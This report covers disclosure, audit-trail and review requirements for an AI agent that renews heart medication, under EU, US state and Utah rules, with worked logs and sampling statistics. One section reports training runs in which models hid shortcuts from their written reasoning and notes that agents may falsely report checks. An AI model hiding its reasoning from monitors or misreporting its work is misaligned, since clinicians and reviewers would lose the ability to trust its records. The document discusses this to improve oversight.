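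Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how staff should oversee and maintain it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of patients. This duty will apply to the lisinopril agent from August 2028, whether or not an EHR vendor supplies it. The instructions are for the hospital, which is also the reader the critics of HTI-5 had in mind.

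Patients are entitled to less information than clinicians. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required makers of systems that talk to people to design those systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Hospitals must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. The lisinopril agent would be high-risk because it is a medical device, but Annex III does not list its use. If it only advised the patient's doctor, the Act would not require anyone to tell the patient.

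### Notices to patients in California and Texas

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. The AI disclosure must appear at the beginning of a letter, on screen throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

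The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. This gives practices a reason to check what the AI writes, but the patient can't tell how carefully they checked it. If the agent drafted "We have renewed your lisinopril" and a doctor approved it after a quick glance, the patient would probably receive it without a notice and assume the doctor had considered her case.

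California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers and operators from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed person is providing the care. An AI agent could not call itself "Dr" or "your nurse", for example. The law only bans creating this false impression, so a company can comply without explaining anything about its product.

Texas has no exemption for AI work that a clinician has reviewed. Since September 2025, SB 1188 has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations, and to review the records the AI creates. Under HB 149, in force since January 2026, providers who use AI in a health service or treatment must disclose it by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The lisinopril patient should therefore be told about the agent even if her doctor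 checked all its work. But neither law requires the notice to include the agent's error rate, and a sentence in the clinic's registration forms might be enough.

### What Doctronic must tell patients and pharmacists

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has more demanding terms. When a patient asks for a renewal, the company must give her four pieces of information before the AI continues:

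- the company's name and contact details
- the fact that she is interacting with generative AI
- exactly how the company will use and share her data, including the conversation itself
- her right to complain to the state office, with a phone number or web address

The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and the patient must acknowledge it before she can use the system. She must also consent to take part, and the option to ask for a physician must stay visible throughout. The company may not sell her data or use it for advertising, even after removing her name.

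The four required items don't include how often physicians disagree with the AI or whether a physician will check the patient's prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Utah excused the AI system from the telehealth duty to create medical records and make them available to patients. She may therefore have trouble finding out later why the system approved or escalated her request, although federal privacy law may give her access to whatever records the company keeps.

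The agreement requires a label on AI-issued renewals. This could help the lisinopril patient, because her pharmacist may have dispensed the spironolactone and could ask about her blood tests. But the label shows only where the prescription came from. If it appears on hundreds of routine renewals, pharmacists may start to ignore it, as doctors do with alerts.

### Drafts for the lisinopril agent

The model card above is the hospital's version of the disclosure. The doctor, the patient and the pharmacist each need a much shorter one. The pharmacist's draft is written for a case where a new blood test has come back normal and the agent has then renewed the drug itself, as Utah's later phases would allow.

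| Reader | Draft |
|---|---|
| Doctor | An AI system prepared this summary. Last potassium test: 14 months ago. A cardiologist has since added spironolactone 25 mg. The 2022 American heart failure guideline calls for a test every six months. The system did not search other hospitals' laboratories. |
| Patient, at the start | You are using an AI system, not talking to a doctor or nurse. It will use your answers and pharmacy history to review your request. Our name, our contact details and a full list of who receives your data are below. You can ask for a physician at any time or complain to the state at the number shown. Please confirm that you have read this. |
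| Patient, after the review | Your last potassium test was 14 months ago. Lisinopril and spironolactone together can raise potassium to a dangerous level, so a doctor will decide about your renewal. |
| Pharmacist | An AI system issued this renewal, and no physician reviewed it first. The patient also takes spironolactone. Potassium last week: 4.6. Call the number below to reach a physician. |

The second message to the patient would do the most to protect her, but none of the notice laws described here requires it. The pharmacist's draft also goes beyond the Utah agreement, which requires only the label and a means of contact.

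### Whether notices change what patients do

Telling people that AI was involved tends to lower their trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed more than 2,000 people the same medical advice under different labels. When the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor, participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

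Disclosure may have only a small effect on patients' satisfaction with ordinary messages. Cavalier and colleagues surveyed patients at Duke University's health system for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). The patients slightly preferred replies written by AI to clinicians' replies, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written them. More than three quarters were satisfied in either case.

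Neither study tested whether a notice helps people spot a mistake. Lower trust could help the lisinopril patient if the agent wrongly renewed her prescription, but it could harm her if she ignored correct advice to have a blood test.

Patients may acknowledge a notice without reading it. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child, and nearly all of them missed the clause. A patient who is about to run out of heart tablets has even more reason to accept terms without reading them, so the warning about her potassium test should appear in the message about her prescription renewal rather than in the terms she accepts at the start.

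## Audit trails and the review of an agent's decisions

Suppose the lisinopril patient goes into hospital with hyperkalaemia a month after an AI agent renewed her prescription. Her doctors, her lawyer and the agent's maker would want to know whether the agent looked for a recent potassium test and what it found. The prescription won't show this, so they would need an audit trail. The law lets the organisations that keep audit trails decide most of what goes in them.

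### What the law requires

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers most healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. They must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data, according to eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003). They must also review their logs regularly. The rule doesn't list the events to record, so a hospital could log every chart the agent opened without recording why it approved a renewal.

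The Security Rule covers the actions of software as well as people. The US health department's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* describes audit trails as records of activity by both users and application processes. The rule allows access only to people and "software programs" with access rights, and it requires a unique name or number to track each user. It doesn't explicitly say that an AI agent needs its own identifier, but if the agent worked through a doctor's account, the log would attribute the agent's activity to the doctor, including opening charts she had never seen.

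The Security Rule requires certain documentation, which organisations must keep for six years. It is less clear whether this includes raw activity logs, so it is safer to keep those for six years too.

The most specific American rules on audit trails apply to electronic prescriptions for controlled substances. Under DEA regulations, the software must record who created, changed, signed or sent each prescription, when, and whether the action succeeded. It must also check the trail daily for security problems, and the prescriber's practice must keep the records for two years. Lisinopril and spironolactone are not controlled substances, so state law mostly determines how long a pharmacy or clinic keeps prescriptions for them. These laws generally cover the prescription and the medical record, not the steps software took to reach a decision.

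The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and oversee its daily operation. Article 12 lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The maker of a prescribing agent must therefore decide which events to log.

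The maker must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same minimum for hospitals under Article 26. Six months is too short for this patient because heart failure guidelines allow up to six months between potassium tests, so a hospital could delete the record of a careless renewal before the next result revealed the problem. Other laws, such as those on medical records, may require the hospital to keep the logs for longer.

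In its contract for the Utah pilot, Doctronic promises to log "every decision point" and make the logs available for review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But the contract doesn't define a decision point. It also limits the storage of patient data to what is clinically necessary for continuity of care and quality assurance, which leaves the company to judge how long to keep detailed logs.

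### What FHIR can record

FHIR, the standard for exchanging health data, has two record types that can describe an agent's actions. An AuditEvent describes something that happened in a computer system, including reads and failed attempts. It has fields for the type of action, the time, the outcome, the people or software involved and the data affected. A Provenance record shows who or what created a piece of data, on whose behalf, when and from which sources.

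For a lisinopril renewal, the server could create an AuditEvent each time the agent read the medication list or searched the laboratory results. A Provenance record could link the new prescription to the agent, the doctor it acted for and the old prescription.

The base standard requires very little of this detail. A valid AuditEvent needs only the type of event, the time, a participant and the system that reported it. Hospitals can add their own fields, but another hospital's software may not be able to interpret them.

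| What a reviewer needs | Where FHIR can put it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | In the record that describes the agent as a device | No requirement to fill it in, and no standard place for the version of the agent's instructions |
| Guideline and formulary versions | As sources in a Provenance record | No dedicated fields, so each developer may record them differently |
| Retrieved text | As a link to the source document | The exact passage that the model received |
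| Tool calls | As one AuditEvent for each request to the server | Calls to tools outside the server, and a standard way to group all the calls in one task |
| Delegated authority | As the person on whose behalf the agent acted, with a link to a policy | Fields for the limits of that authority, such as which drugs the agent may renew |

It is especially hard to show afterwards that a test result was missing when an agent made its decision. An AuditEvent can store the search that the agent ran, but it normally doesn't store the results. If the laboratory later corrects a code or adds an old result, the same search will return different results. A reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the agent ignored a potassium result that it never received.

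### The log of the lisinopril case

The log below is for an agent inside a clinic's own EHR. The dates, versions and test values are illustrative.

| Time | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December, 09:14:02 | Patient requests a renewal | Patient's identifier; lisinopril 20 mg oral tablet, RxNorm 314077, once daily |
| 09:14:03 | Agent starts the task | Agent's own identifier; model version; version of its instructions; clinic policy that lets it renew listed drugs when tests are up to date |
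| 09:14:05 | Agent reads the medication orders | Query and results: lisinopril 20 mg; spironolactone 25 mg, added by a cardiologist |
| 09:14:06 | Agent searches for potassium results | All LOINC codes searched; this clinic's laboratory only; latest result 4.4 mmol/L, 14 months ago |
| 09:14:07 | Server checks interactions | Warning about hyperkalaemia with spironolactone; version of the interaction database; agent did not override the warning |
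| 09:14:08 | Code applies the monitoring rule | 2022 American heart failure guideline; rule version; limit of six months; result "test overdue" |
| 09:14:09 | Agent escalates | No prescription written; reason for escalation; full text of the messages to the doctor and the patient |
| 11:32:40 | Doctor opens the case | Doctor's identifier; she views the laboratory results and the cardiologist's letter |
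| 11:36:15 | Doctor decides | 14-day supply of lisinopril and a blood test, both under her own signature |
| 4 December, 16:20:00 | Laboratory reports the result | Potassium 5.2 mmol/L, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL; linked to the original request |

The audit trail records where the agent searched for a potassium test as well as what it found. If the patient had a test at another hospital last month, a reviewer could see that the agent had no access to that hospital's laboratory. Without this detail, "no recent test" could mean that nobody had tested her, that the agent had used the wrong code or that it had never searched.

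The doctor's entries show that she opened the laboratory results and spent about three and a half minutes on the case. This is better evidence that she thought carefully than her signature alone, though it doesn't prove it.

### Proposals for logging and identifying agents

Noori, Boussina and their co-authors have proposed a common format for such logs, called MedLog. Ordinary EHR audit logs don't capture the use of AI models, according to Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*. MedLog creates a record each time a person or a program calls a model. The record has nine fields:

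- a header with times and identifiers
- the model and its version
- the person or software that called it
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- internal material, such as retrieved text and written reasoning
- the outputs
- later outcomes
- feedback from users

The software sends the first part of a MedLog record before the model answers, so a failed call is still logged. Outcomes can be added months later. Shared identifiers link the calls that belong to one task; FHIR has no standard way to do this. MedLog can also work with FHIR, for example by linking its records to AuditEvents.

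A hospital can collect these records at the gateway that all calls to the model pass through. This is safer than having the agent write its own log, because an agent may report "potassium checked" without having run the search. MedLog's collector accepts new messages through a write-only channel, so programs cannot use that channel to read the log.

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four health systems. At Bern's university hospital, it logged BEACON, a model that warns intensive-care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. The log showed that, among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, BEACON's average risk score fell from 0.18 when laboratory results were less than two hours old to 0.01 when they were more than 22 hours old. Doctors could therefore be reassured by a score that was low only because nobody had tested the patient recently. Earlier testing had found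 only a minor effect because it left out cases in which key measurements were missing.

A renewal agent could fail in the same way if it treated a missing potassium result as a good sign. But none of the four pilots involved an agent that prescribes, and the study doesn't show that logging improved patients' health.

Full logs are also costly and sensitive, because they can reproduce much of a patient's chart. MedLog can reduce this risk by storing links to the clinical data instead of copies. The links work only while the original data remain available and unchanged, so the hospital has to preserve old versions of the record. Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping full details during pilots and after major updates, and only a sample at other times. For an agent that renews heart drugs by itself, the inputs and the rule's result seem worth keeping for every case.

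Identifying the agent is a separate problem. Many FHIR servers control access through OAuth, a standard that gives an app a digital token specifying what it may read or write. An extension called token exchange lets the token identify both the doctor who delegated a task and the software acting for her. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* proposes labeling AI-produced data and linking it to the model that produced it.

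These methods can establish which agent acted and for whom, but they don't by themselves express a clinical limit such as "renew lisinopril only with a potassium test from the past six months". The clinic has to write that limit as a policy, have software enforce it and log which version of the policy applied.

### Why written reasoning is not a sufficient record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is another output of the model, and it can omit what actually influenced the decision. Saving it as the explanation can therefore mislead a reviewer, who might read "the patient's potassium is stable, so renewal is safe" and assume that this was why the agent approved the prescription.

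*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a run where a penalty applied to the model's reasoning, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

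The run was small, and no production model came from it, so 36.4% is not an estimate for medical agents. But the run does show that training can make a model's reasoning look better without improving its behaviour. This may happen even if the developer never penalises the reasoning directly. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that, in simple test environments, penalising a model for mentioning something in its answer also removed it from the reasoning. A company that trained its agent to send patients fewer alarming messages about potassium might therefore also make the agent's reasoning less informative.

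Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a log can't record that reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping because it can reveal a misread date or a confused drug name. Reviewers should treat it as a clue and check it against the searches, results and alerts in the log.

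Running the model again doesn't solve the problem either. At the University of California San Diego's hospitals, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered questions from patients' records for sepsis care reports. The software asked the model the same question several times. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed, but for about 16% of patient-question combinations, at least one answer differed. A second run might therefore approve a renewal that the first run escalated, and a reviewer still wouldn't know the reason for either decision.

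In a rule executor, such as the one in MedDEx, ordinary code makes the decision. If the clinic saves the patient's facts and the version of the rules, a reviewer can run the code again and see the same steps lead to a conclusion such as "test overdue". She can also change the test date to last week and see whether the conclusion changes. Rerunning the code shows only that it followed the rules. To check whether the language model extracted the right facts, she needs the original laboratory result or the passage from the notes.

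### How much 250 clean cases prove

A good log lets someone review a case, but the clinic also has to decide how many cases to review. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, physicians check every renewal for a set number of cases, originally 250 patients. Even if they find no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true error rate could be above zero, because a rare error may not have occurred yet.

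If each renewal has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 cases with no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate, p, is about 1.2%. If the next 1,000 cases are also free of serious errors, the total is 1,250 and the limit falls to about 0.24%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the limit.

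| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | About 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But 250 cases without an error are too few to show that a system is safe enough to renew heart drugs for tens of thousands of people without review.

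The calculation is also valid only if the cases are independent. Noori and colleagues point out that records from the same patient are not, and they adjust their own statistics for this. If 250 renewals came from 100 patients, and the agent tended to be right or wrong about all of a patient's drugs together, the evidence would be closer to that from 100 independent cases, and the limit would be about 3%.

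The mix of drugs matters even more. If only 20 of the 250 renewals were for spironolactone and none had an error, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as about 14%.

### Random and risk-based samples

In the last phase of the Utah pilot, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the agent makes ten serious errors in a month. A 5% random sample misses each error with a probability of 95%, so the chance of finding at least one is:

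1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With a 10% sample, the chance rises to about 65%. Both figures assume the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 60% of them, perhaps because she has seen the agent's answer first, the chance with a 5% sample falls to about 26%. Even if she recognised every error, the clinic would need six months of 5% samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the agent would have made about 60 errors by then.

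Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on risky cases, such as patients who take two drugs that raise potassium or whose tests are old. For example, an agent might process 1,000 renewals in a month and make ten errors. A simple rule flags 100 of the renewals as risky, and these include eight of the errors. If physicians have time for 50 reviews, they would find an average of four errors by choosing at random from the flagged cases, compared with 0.5 by choosing at random from all 1,000.

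| How physicians use the 50 reviews | Chance of finding at least one error | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all renewals | 40% | 0.5 |
| Random sample of flagged renewals only | More than 99% | 4 |
| 40 flagged renewals and 10 others | About 99% | 3.2 |

Reviewing only flagged cases finds the most errors but always misses the two outside that group. It also gives a misleading picture of the overall error rate, because 8% of flagged cases contain errors, compared with 1% of all cases. Mixing the two methods sacrifices little in this example. The ten other reviews will rarely find an error in any one month, but over time they can show whether the flagging rule is missing a whole type of problem. To estimate the overall error rate, the clinic has to weight the two groups by their actual sizes.

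The flags should come from data that the agent doesn't control. In Bern, a sample based on BEACON's own risk scores would have included too many patients with recent test results and left out many whose results were dangerously old. For the lisinopril agent, a separate program could check the laboratory database for the date of the last potassium test.

Random samples can also miss small groups of patients. In New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of evening appointments would be missed, but 58.5% were. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain one or none. Reserving some reviews for each drug and each important group of patients would reduce this risk in a renewal service.

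### Incident reports and outcome data

Patients and pharmacists may notice errors that no sampled review would catch. For example, a pharmacist may know that a cardiologist stopped a drug last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". From the second phase, the company must also measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. A sudden rise in these requests could be an early sign of a problem with one drug or one version of the agent.

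Each month, the company must report physicians' rates of agreement separately for approvals and refusals. Separate rates are more useful than one combined figure because an agent could refuse correctly almost every time and still approve too many dangerous renewals.

A lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety. If the lisinopril patient collapsed at home, emergency doctors might treat her high potassium without knowing that an AI system had renewed her tablets. Doctronic would then never learn of the case.

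Outcome data can fill part of this gap because they don't depend on anyone suspecting the agent. A clinic could link each renewal to later potassium results, hospital admissions and deaths, then compare these outcomes with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. The comparison has to account for who gets tested, because if the agent orders more blood tests than doctors do, it may appear to cause more hyperkalaemia when it only finds more.

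Outcomes can also show that a reviewer was wrong. In a Vietnamese pilot of alerts for severe tetanus, Noori and colleagues examined one case in which a clinician had dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the patient's condition became severe. A review based only on the clinician's opinion at the time would not have counted those alerts as correct. One case can't establish how common this is, but it is a reason to record later outcomes in the log.

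An outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was right. A patient can develop hyperkalaemia even after a careful renewal, and most careless renewals probably do no harm. If a potassium result is above 5.5 mmol/L after a renewal, someone should therefore check the log to see what the agent found, which rule it applied and whether a doctor saw the case.
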